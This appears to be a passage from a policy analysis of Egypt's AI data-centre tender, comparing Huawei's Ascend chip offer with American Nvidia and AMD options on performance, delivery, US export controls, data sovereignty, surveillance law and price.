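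Egypt could also lose this option for political reasons. The Belfer Center paper warns that Washington might allow its allies less freedom to deal with China, and so force Egypt to make the choice it has tried to avoid.

### Control and lawful use first

Huawei's proposal includes iFlytek software that would recognise people and vehicles and check them against a national population database. Similar software can run on Nvidia chips. Some commentators therefore think Egypt should first decide who will control the system and what limits the law will place on it.

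Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that keeping servers inside Egypt is only one part of data sovereignty. A server can stand in Cairo while a foreign company controls its software, updates and encryption keys. That company could use the keys to read the stored data and the updates to change what the server does. Azzam agreed that Egypt would need access to the software, updates and keys, especially if the system held military, financial or health records. He also recommended training local engineers and involving Egyptian companies in maintenance, because the project could otherwise make the country more dependent on foreign technology.

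Amit turns these concerns into contract terms. An Egyptian body should hold the keys, Egyptian operators should have full administrator access, and the state should own the records that show who used the system. When the two sides sign the contract, they should also fix the cost of leaving it. The main reason to settle these terms first is that a buyer has the most bargaining power while suppliers are still competing.

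Control by the Egyptian state would not by itself protect Egyptians from that state, because a security agency that held every key could search the population database freely. Amit therefore also wants legal limits on surveillance in place before the machines start running. Article 3 of Egypt's data-protection law exempts national security bodies, so the law would not cover some of the most sensitive uses. Amit notes that the government could change this exemption on its own, whichever chips it buys.

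Replacing Huawei with an American supplier would therefore not solve the problem, because the same agencies could run the same searches on different chips. This holds only if Washington imposes no limits of its own, and it is still unclear whether it will. It could write a condition against mass surveillance into its export licences, which might protect Egyptians to some extent. But a later administration could drop the condition, and it would cover only the American machines.

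In practice, the government would have to restrict its own security services, and it has little reason to do so if it wants surveillance. New laws also take time, while Huawei proposes to finish in a year. Egypt could shorten the delay by starting with less sensitive work, such as school tutoring, and keeping the population database off the new machines until the law is ready.

### The factual questions behind the four views

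The four groups disagree partly about what Egypt should value, but much of the dispute turns on five questions of fact:

- Are Ascend chips good enough for the work Egypt has in mind, and can Huawei deliver 2,008 of them within a year?
- Which government could stop the chips, spare parts or software updates from reaching Egypt, or penalise Egypt for using them?
- What would each offer cost over its lifetime, in a currency that Egypt can obtain, and is there enough electricity to run the machines?
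- Who would hold the keys and write the updates, and would any law limit what Egyptian agencies could do with the data?
- Would Washington and Beijing let Egypt buy from both of them?

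## What the chips can do and whether Huawei can deliver them

Huawei's Ascend chips are much slower than the best that Nvidia and AMD sell, but 2,008 of them would be enough for most of the work the Egyptian government has described so far. The order is also small compared with Huawei's output. Egypt's main risks are that its engineers would struggle with Huawei's software and that Huawei would serve Chinese customers first.

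### Speed, memory and links

An accelerator's arithmetic speed, measured in PFLOPS (a million billion calculations per second), depends on the number format. A chip can usually multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision. Memory size limits how large a model one chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that memory. The links between chips carry intermediate results around the cluster.

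Eric Xu (2025), a deputy chairman of Huawei, announced the 950DT's specifications in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a year before the chip's release. Most of the American figures below come from Nvidia and AMD themselves. Nvidia advertises 72 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for a server with eight B300 chips, but this assumes that the chips can skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Without that shortcut, the speed is half as high, or 4.5 PFLOPS per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the same figure. The link speeds for AMD's chips come from technical notes by Lockwood and from StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

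The table's figures for the older 910B are rougher. They are half the 910C's, because TrendForce (2025) reported that Huawei made the later chip by joining two 910Bs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists no 8-bit floating-point format for the 910C, so the 910B presumably has none either.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links, both directions (TB/s) |
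|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | None; about 0.4 at 16 bits | 64 | 1.6 | About 0.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 | 268 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 17.5 | 288 | 22 | 3.6 |
| AMD MI355X | 5 | 288 | 8 | About 1.1 |
| AMD MI455X | 20.1 | 432 | 23.3 | About 3.6 |

Huawei's 950DT has less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory bandwidth. The research group Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's H100 from 2022, which has similar memory bandwidth and about twice the arithmetic speed. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei roughly four years behind.

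The 950DT's quoted link speed is higher than the B300's, but the two figures measure different things. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with a shared network. In a large cluster, data for a distant chip may pass through several switches, any of which may be congested.

The chips Egypt receives might also fall short of the announced figures. Huawei said the 950PR, a related chip with slower memory than the 950DT, would reach 2 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic and have 128 GB of memory. The first card with that chip reached 1.56 PFLOPS and had 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that Huawei ships in 2026 to have 96 GB instead of the announced 144 GB. Egypt should therefore ask for the memory size in writing.

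### How many Nvidia chips the order equals

The training cloud's 1,408 chips, at 1 PFLOPS each in 8-bit arithmetic, would have a total peak speed of 1,408 PFLOPS. About 313 B300s, at 4.5 PFLOPS each, would match that and would need 40 eight-chip servers.

If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, the order would equal 446 B300s, which fits Bloomberg's estimate of "a few hundred". If Huawei supplied 910Bs for inference and Egypt ran them at 16 bits, it would equal about 366.

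| Measure | 1,408 Ascend 950DTs equal | 2,008 Ascend 950DTs equal |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 313 B300s | 446 B300s |
| 4-bit speed | 209 B300s | 297 B300s |
| Memory bandwidth | 704 B300s | 1,004 B300s |
| 8-bit speed, against Nvidia's newest chip | 80 Rubins | 115 Rubins |

"A few hundred" is a high estimate if Rubin is the standard. AMD's newest system, a rack of 72 MI455Xs, has a peak of about 1,450 PFLOPS, slightly more than the whole Ascend training cloud. However, the cloud's 1,408 Ascends would have more than six times as much total memory as the rack and over three times the memory bandwidth.

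### Why the real speed is lower

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long. In training, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips must combine their results before the next step. Arithmetic units sit idle while data travel between chips, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Well-tuned training runs commonly reach 30% to 50% of peak speed.

Unlike training, inference is limited by memory bandwidth. To produce each token, a short piece of text, a chip has to read most of the model's parameters from memory but does fairly little arithmetic with them. A 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B300. Huawei's chips are therefore less of a handicap for running chatbots than for training them.

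Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which two programs for running models on the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Because Huawei's software is less mature, Epoch AI thinks the gap with Nvidia is wider in practice than on paper.

The layout of the cluster also affects its speed. Huawei's largest standard system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 64 chips in each computing cabinet, and 1,408 chips would fill exactly 22 cabinets. Huawei may therefore have offered Egypt part of a SuperPoD, although no published account confirms this. Sixteen cabinets form a group of 1,024 chips, so the other six would belong to a second group, and data moving between the groups would pass through an extra layer of switches. Nvidia clusters have a similar limit, since the data speed per chip is nine times lower between 72-chip racks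 than within them, but an Nvidia cluster would need far fewer chips for the same work.

Long training runs also have to recover from failures. Huawei claims its Ascend 950 cloud service can keep a training job going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei's own staff operate that service. To get the same results in its own data centre, Egypt would need the same recovery tools and people who know how to use them.

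### What Egypt could do with the cluster

Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and each token of text. If the 1,408 chips ran at a cautious 20% of their peak speed, they could do about 2.4 × 10²² calculations a day. That leads to the following rough times:

| Task | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open model with 40 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 1 day |
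| Train an Arabic model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, using 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 3–4 days |
| Train a model with 40 billion parameters from scratch, using 4 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²³ | 40 days |
| Complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ | 11 years |

A real project would take several times longer, because developers test many versions before the final run and repeat the ones that fail. Even so, the cluster could comfortably produce a successor to Karnak, and the shortage of good Arabic text might delay the work more than the shortage of computing power. The cluster would be far too small for Egypt to compete with the leading AI companies.

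How many people the 600 inference chips could serve depends on usage. If each chip is a 950DT holding one copy of Karnak, it has to read about 80 GB of parameters to produce each token. At 4 TB/s this takes 20 milliseconds, so each user could receive at most 50 tokens a second. A chip can answer several people at once because one pass through the parameters produces the next token for all of them. With 32 people per chip, each receiving a more realistic 25 tokens a second, the 600 chips could write 19,200 answers at once.

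If each person asks ten questions a day, each answer has 400 tokens, and a tenth of the day's questions arrive in the busiest hour, the system could serve about 4.3 million people a day. With 910Bs, the figure would drop to about 1.7 million, because each copy of the model would need two chips and would run more slowly. Answers that require long reasoning use far more tokens. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the 950DTs could serve only about 170,000 people a day.

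These are illustrations of scale, not forecasts. The inference clusters could support a large pilot of the school tutor or the assistant for citizens, but not heavy daily use by tens of millions of Egyptians.

### CANN and CUDA

Most AI developers describe their models in a general tool such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch then calls kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA supplies kernels for Nvidia chips, along with a compiler and the code that moves data between chips. CANN does the same for Ascend chips, which cannot run kernels written for CUDA.

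Moving a finished model is easier than this suggests. Its parameters are just numbers, so engineers can copy the file unchanged. If the model uses common operations, they can load it in an Ascend-compatible version of PyTorch or vLLM, a popular program for serving models. They then have to rewrite any custom CUDA kernels, check that the answers match those from the old machines, and adjust the settings until the model runs fast enough. Karnak is based on Alibaba's widely used Qwen, so it should be one of the easier models to move to Ascend.

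Moving a training project takes more work because engineers also have to divide the model among hundreds of chips, time the exchange of data, and find small numerical errors that can ruin a run after days of apparently normal progress. Other people's solutions to these problems are much easier to find for CUDA than for CANN.

Huawei is trying to narrow the gap. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025 and to open the interfaces to the rest, and Epoch AI reports that many components are now public. The 950 series can also divide a calculation among many small threads that each handle their own piece of data, as CUDA does. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which is efficient but harder to program.

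Under Huawei's offer, if Egypt trained a model in 8-bit floating point on the 950DTs, engineers would have to convert it to another format before the 910Bs could run it. They would also have to maintain software for two chip designs. Egypt would do better to insist on the 950DT for inference too.

### Experience with training on Ascend

The best-known attempt by a company other than Huawei to train a large model on Ascend failed. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek and another leading Chinese developer, Moonshot, were still using Nvidia hardware.

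In 2025, Huawei's researchers published a paper on Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that they trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. That model was far larger than anything Egypt has proposed, so the chips are clearly capable of such work. But the researchers had direct access to the people who designed the chips and the software.

DeepSeek's failure also predates the 950 series. The company still intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. DeepSeek could use them only for inference, so the plan does not prove that the training problems are over.

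Egypt would most likely be able to run existing models well on Ascend after some work, but would need Huawei's help with training. A contract could require Huawei to keep engineers in Cairo until Egyptian staff had completed a training run themselves. The government could also ask for a test with Karnak before signing, since Huawei now has 950DT chips in operation.

### How many chips Huawei can make

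American export controls restrict two parts of Huawei's production. The first is the processor. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Larger chips would partly make up for this, but they are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why the 950's two pieces of silicon are smaller than the 910C's.

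Memory is currently the tighter limit. Fast accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign-made stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

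Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 total breaks down as follows:

- 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to obtain;
- 430,000 910Cs, with memory from the foreign stockpile or from smuggling in 2025;
- 320,000 950DTs, about 240,000 of them with Chinese memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory.

The split is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year. Each is much faster than a Huawei chip, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power.

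Egypt's order of 2,008 chips is small even by Huawei's standards, equal to about 0.6% of the estimated 950DT output for 2026. The estimate includes no new 910Bs, so Huawei would probably have to supply any from older stock.

Chinese demand is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips alone equal half of the year's estimated 950DT production, though Huawei could spread the deliveries over a longer period. An Nvidia spokesperson said that export controls had left China's data-centre market to competitors such as Huawei (Bajwa, 2025, *Huawei Seeks Global Markets for Its AI Chips As Alternative to Nvidia's*). ServerNews reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that a new ban on Chinese companies' remote access to AI accelerators would speed up development of Chinese alternatives.

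Huawei still has good reasons to set aside 2,008 chips for Egypt. The sale would give it a working example to show other governments. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that a person familiar with the company told Bloomberg its strategy abroad largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with each country. Beijing has good relations with Cairo.

Huawei is less certain to fill later orders than the first one. Once the foreign memory runs out, its output of its best chips will depend on memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese supplier, and on smuggling. Other Chinese chip designers will compete for the same memory. If Egypt started small and planned to expand, as some supporters of the Huawei option suggest, it would need firm commitments for additional and replacement chips.

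### The 950DT and the 12-month timetable

When Huawei made its offer, the 950DT was not yet on general sale, but Xu had promised it for the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei met that date, at least in China. In September Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom started a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 of the chips, not much smaller than the training cloud for Egypt. Huawei's commercial cloud service with the 950 series opened in China on 30 September.

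Chip production should therefore not prevent Huawei from finishing within 12 months of a contract. But the 950DT would probably no longer be Huawei's best chip by then. Huawei has brought forward the launch of its successor, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Xu said the 960 series would have twice the speed, memory and memory bandwidth of the 950. Egypt could ask for an option to switch to the 960DT, or for a lower price on the 950DT.

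### Huawei's record of selling Ascend abroad

The main doubt about delivery is that Huawei is not publicly known to have completed an export of Ascend chips. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, a version of a Bloomberg report, describes the talks in Saudi Arabia as the most advanced of Huawei's 2025 approaches to the Gulf and Southeast Asia, with the state data and AI authority among those involved. A university in the United Arab Emirates showed no interest, and the status of talks in Thailand was unclear. Malaysia discussed about 3,000 chips before distancing itself from the project, and Huawei said it had shipped none there.

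Supply was part of the problem. Instead of exporting the 910C, Huawei offered foreign customers remote access to a system in China that used it. A former American official estimated at the time that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Chinese demand exceeded one million. The official's production estimate is far below Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for the same year, partly because it left out a large reserve of processors that TSMC had already made.

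Huawei has since promoted the 950DT more widely. It presented the chip at an event in South Korea in 2025, and the head of its Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to sell it in the region, The Next Web reported. Neither effort is known to have led to a sale.

No completed export of the chips appears to have become public between August and early December 2026. Huawei did start selling foreign customers remote access to its chips, which is easier than selling the chips themselves. In November, a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers, which cost about $150 million, began operating in Shantou, on China's southern coast. Users abroad send their data through submarine cables to be processed there. On 30 November, Huawei also opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers.

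These services would let Egyptian engineers try the software before the government commits. They could not replace the tender if ministries have to keep their data in Egypt, and they do not show that Huawei can install and maintain a large Ascend cluster in another country.

### Delivery of American chips

Nvidia's production record is much stronger. The company says it is shipping the B300 and that Rubin is moving into full production. AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026 and expected large-scale installations of its 72-chip rack in the second half of the year.

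Neither company publishes a standard delivery time for a customer like Egypt. The wait depends on the server manufacturer, the configuration and how much of the output larger buyers have already reserved. About 450 B300s would match Huawei's whole offer in 8-bit arithmetic, and that is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. A cloud company such as Microsoft could perhaps supply them from its existing orders. An American consortium could therefore probably get the chips within 12 months if Washington granted the export licence in time.

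## Which government could cut off the chips

The United States could interfere with either purchase. Shipping American AI chips to Egypt requires an export licence, and the US Commerce Department suspects that Huawei made its Ascend chips in breach of American export law. China could also hold back Huawei's chips, though it has no publicly known licensing rule for them.

### Why American chips for Egypt need a licence

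The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, as well as some foreign products made with them. In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese buyers could still look for them in other countries. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that its A100 and H100 chips also needed licences for some Middle Eastern countries, the South China Morning Post reported. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 from 17 November 2023.

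The United States places Egypt in country groups D:4, because of concerns about missile technology, and D:3, because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Jordan are in the same two groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official country list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, also places Egypt in Group B, whose members can receive some other controlled goods without a licence. Egypt needs licences for AI chips because the bureau reused an older list of countries, not because of anything Egypt did with AI.

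A data-centre chip needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more. This score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest score counts. Some chips with lower scores also need a licence if their speed is high relative to their silicon area.

| Chip | Peak speed | Approximate score |
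|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.4 PFLOPS at 16 bits | 6,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 8,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 PFLOPS at 4 bits | 54,000 |

### How a seller gets a licence

The exporter, not the Egyptian government, applies for the licence. A server manufacturer, for example, would file an application through the bureau's online system, describing the chips and stating the buyer, the end users and the purpose. The bureau normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. The US government is supposed to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, but the time the applicant takes to answer questions doesn't count.

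Under the 2023 rule, officials apply a presumption of approval for Egypt unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in group D:5, a list of arms-embargoed states that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) repeated that such companies need a licence wherever they are located. Huawei would therefore need a licence to add Nvidia chips to its Cairo cloud region.

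Licensing decisions can still be slow under a presumption of approval. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were slowing licences for large sales to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. A consortium that the State Department had assembled would probably get a faster decision. Private projects such as Africa Data Centres Egypt also need export licences for their Nvidia chips, whatever happens in the government tender.

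A US export licence can include conditions that continue after delivery. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires recipients to check who their customers are and to prevent unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. It also requires testing before shipment and limits sales to China to half the quantity of the same product sold for use in the United States. Egypt is unlikely to face that quota, but customer checks and limits on remote use would make sense in an Egyptian licence, since Washington's main worry about third countries is that they might pass computing power to China.

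### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that divided countries into tiers. The rule would have set a national cap on advanced chip imports for most countries, including Egypt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Egypt gained little from this, because the older licence requirement for D:4 countries still applied to it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms that the bureau kept enforcing the chip licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries while not enforcing the worldwide one, which remained in the regulations.

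The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the worldwide system in November 2026 without creating a new one. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, in line with an executive order. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the three D groups and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips.

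American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption does not cover D:4 countries, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without a licence but would need one for Cairo.

The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Now a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power from controlled chips to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 220 Nvidia B300s.

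This limit affects Egypt's plan to sell computing abroad. A data centre with the roughly 450 B300s needed to match Huawei's offer could rent about half of them to Chinese companies before it needed the extra licence. Splitting the work among several of the planned "mega" data centres might not avoid the limit, because the bureau counts linked sites together. The limit also applies to customers who sign up years after the chips are delivered, so an Egyptian operator would have to keep checking who owns its customers.

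The Bureau of Industry and Security may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, with options that include import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the bureau may still revise it. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Egypt might have to persuade them as well as the Commerce Department.

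### What the Emirates gained

The Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment. It said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Access to American chips then became easier in July 2026, but the change is narrower than reports of a new national status suggest.

The bureau moved the country out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group made up mostly of close American allies. It nevertheless kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the Emirates, except when the recipients are:

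- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and the related company Core42;
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives further notice. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the approval. Becoming American companies is a much more demanding condition than removing Huawei equipment.

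If Egypt received the same terms as the Emirates, its communications ministry could buy Nvidia chips without a licence. State-controlled Telecom Egypt probably could not, because the Emirati exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. Egypt would also leave D:4, whose members face extra controls on goods intended for missiles or for drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Those controls might matter if the Egyptian armed forces shared the new machines.

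Egypt could not expect the same terms as the Emirates just for rejecting Huawei. The official reasons for the change, published in the Federal Register, include the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, more than $1 trillion of investment there, and a system of export controls that American officials help to monitor. Huawei is not among them. The change also came more than two years after G42 began to drop Chinese equipment.

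### Huawei and the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers have since needed a licence to sell it American goods or technology, and in 2020 the department extended the requirement to many foreign-made products that rely on American technology. iFlytek, Huawei's partner for applications in the Egyptian bid, has been on the list since October 2019, when the department accused it and other companies of helping to repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

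The Entity List restricts what companies may sell to Huawei, but it does not by itself forbid Egypt to buy from Huawei. Egyptian companies have used Huawei network equipment throughout the period since the listing.

Because of the listing, an Egyptian operator might need an American licence to return a failed server to Huawei if the server contained controlled American components. The operator could avoid this by having Huawei's engineers repair the server in Egypt with Chinese parts.

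### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

Buying Ascend chips carries a more direct legal risk because of General Prohibition 10. This rule bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item covered by American export law while knowing that someone broke that law in connection with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025) explains how the bureau applies the rule to Chinese AI chips.

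The bureau reasons that a Chinese chip designer probably uses American software, and that the factory probably uses machines based on American technology. American law can therefore cover the chip even if nobody in the United States touched it. The designer would usually have needed an American licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send the finished chips back. Huawei is also on the Entity List, which adds another licence requirement. The bureau considers it likely that nobody obtained these licences, so it presumes that the chips were produced in violation of American law.

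By publishing this view, the bureau also made it harder for buyers to plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025) notes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the warning addresses people and companies both in the United States and abroad.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Huawei offered the 910B as an option for Egypt's inference clusters, so this part of the bid falls directly under the warning. The 950 series is not listed because Huawei announced it only in September 2025. But the bureau calls its list "not exhaustive" and extends the same presumption to any Chinese-designed chip that meets the technical threshold for export controls. The 950DT scores 8,000, above the threshold of 4,800, so choosing it over the 910B would not remove the risk. Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* also interprets the guidance as covering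 Chinese chips well beyond the three named.

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats the Commerce Department's guidance on Ascend chips as effectively a ban on using, financing or servicing them, for foreigners as well as Americans, while Freshfields writes that dealings in them "may potentially violate" the rules. The department first said in a press statement that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about risks. The guidance interprets existing law, and Huawei could dispute the facts behind the presumption for a particular chip.

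Egypt could not easily show that buying Ascend chips complied with American export rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tells buyers to confirm that their supplier has American authorisation both for sending the design to the factory and for receiving the finished chips. Huawei is unlikely to have either. According to Crowell & Moring, the usual licence exceptions do not override General Prohibition 10, which requires its own waiver.

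Even a trial could be a legal problem. The bureau promises not to act against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, such as by destructive testing of an individual chip. Running Karnak on a borrowed Ascend server for several weeks looks more like ordinary use. Egyptian officials should get legal advice before accepting such a loan or renting Ascend computing from Huawei's cloud.

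### Who could face penalties

American law sets the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Administrative fines can reach roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Violators can also lose their export privileges, which bars them from trading in goods covered by the regulations and may hurt a technology company more than a fine.

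There is no well-known case of the United States penalising anyone merely for using an Ascend chip. This is weak evidence that users are safe, because there have been few foreign users to penalise. Washington has punished companies for supplying Huawei. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling it hard drives without a licence.

The United States would find it difficult to prosecute an Egyptian ministry, and imprisoning officials of a partner government would be a drastic step. Companies involved in the project are more exposed. General Prohibition 10 covers finance and servicing, so a bank that financed the chips or a contractor that maintained them could also be at risk. If Telecom Egypt hosted the machines, it would have to weigh that business against the risk of losing American equipment for the rest of its network. Egypt could reduce this risk by using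 a separate operator that does not depend on American suppliers, although few experienced operators are in that position.

### Malaysia's reversal

Malaysia shows that Washington can discourage a purchase without imposing a penalty. On 19 May 2025, six days after the bureau issued its guidance, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips as part of a national AI system. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, publicly drew attention to the plan. Teo's office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation.

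The reversal did not secure lasting access to American chips either. In November 2026 the bureau added Malaysia to the countries that need licences, because of the risk of diversion rather than the Huawei plan.

Malaysia withdrew before Huawei had delivered anything. If Egypt gave in to American pressure after signing a contract and paying a deposit, it could lose months and perhaps the deposit.

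### What China could do

China has no publicly known export licence requirement specifically for AI accelerators. Beijing could create one, because its 2020 Export Control Law allows it to restrict goods on security grounds. It used export licensing in 2025 to control several rare earths. It could also tell Huawei not to ship the chips.

iFlytek's part of the offer could need Chinese approval sooner than the chips would. In 2020 China put speech recognition and several related AI technologies on its list of technologies with restricted exports. Selling a finished application may not count as exporting the technology behind it, but giving Egyptian engineers the source code or training methods could. If Egypt wants such access, it should make the supplier responsible for obtaining any Chinese licence.

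On 21 May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that any organisation or person that carries out the American measures against Chinese chips, or helps to do so, may be breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and could face legal consequences. The warning matters most to companies with staff or assets in China. Egypt would have little to fear from choosing Nvidia in an open tender, which is an ordinary purchasing decision. Cancelling a signed Huawei contract and citing the American guidance as the reason would be riskier.

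### Refusal, lost support or penalties

The greatest risk for Egypt is that the chips never arrive. With American chips, the likely cause would be a slow export licence or conditions that Cairo will not accept, such as limits on military use or surveillance. Washington is less likely to refuse a first order outright, because American diplomats want to win it, but Egypt would be less sure of later orders once the competition with Huawei was over. Huawei needs no American export licence, so the likely cause there would be American pressure on Cairo before delivery.

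Losing support is a smaller danger in the first years. Accelerators Egypt owns will keep running without permission from Washington or Beijing, though they will eventually need repairs and new software. If 5% of the chips failed each year, Egypt would need about 100 replacement Ascends annually, or 22 B300s for an equivalent American system. It could buy several years' worth of spares with the original order. General Prohibition 10 can cut off support for American chips too, because servicing an Nvidia server could become illegal for anyone who knew that its owner had broken the licence terms. Rented computing is the least secure option, since an operator such as Microsoft could suspend the service at once if Washington required it.

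Penalties for using Ascend chips are the least likely outcome for the Egyptian state but could do the most damage to Egyptian companies. The risk would rise if the United States wanted to deter other countries by punishing the first large foreign buyer. Egypt could reduce the risk by asking the Commerce Department for a written position before signing with Huawei, but asking would invite American pressure. Under either contract, Egypt should pay for chips only as they arrive and require the supplier to return any deposit if a government blocks delivery.

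## Price, finance and electricity

Neither Huawei nor the Egyptian government had published a price for the bid by early December 2026. Adeli and Mohamed Azzam expect Huawei to be cheaper, but chip prices reported during 2026 do not clearly support this view.

### What the chips cost

Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives the most recent price for the Ascend 950DT. Two unnamed people said in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) per card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The cause was a worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chipmakers buy much of theirs on the grey market, at several times the price buyers elsewhere pay.

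DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 chips implies a much lower price. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) estimates the order's value at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. Egypt's order is one-eightieth the size, so Egypt could not expect that price on commercial grounds alone, but Huawei might offer it to win its first known export.

Huawei could also save money by supplying the older 910B for inference. Reuters reported that the price of the 910C, which contains two 910Bs, had risen to more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400. If a 910B costs half as much, using 600 of them would cut about $17 million from the bill at September prices, but Egypt would get much slower machines.

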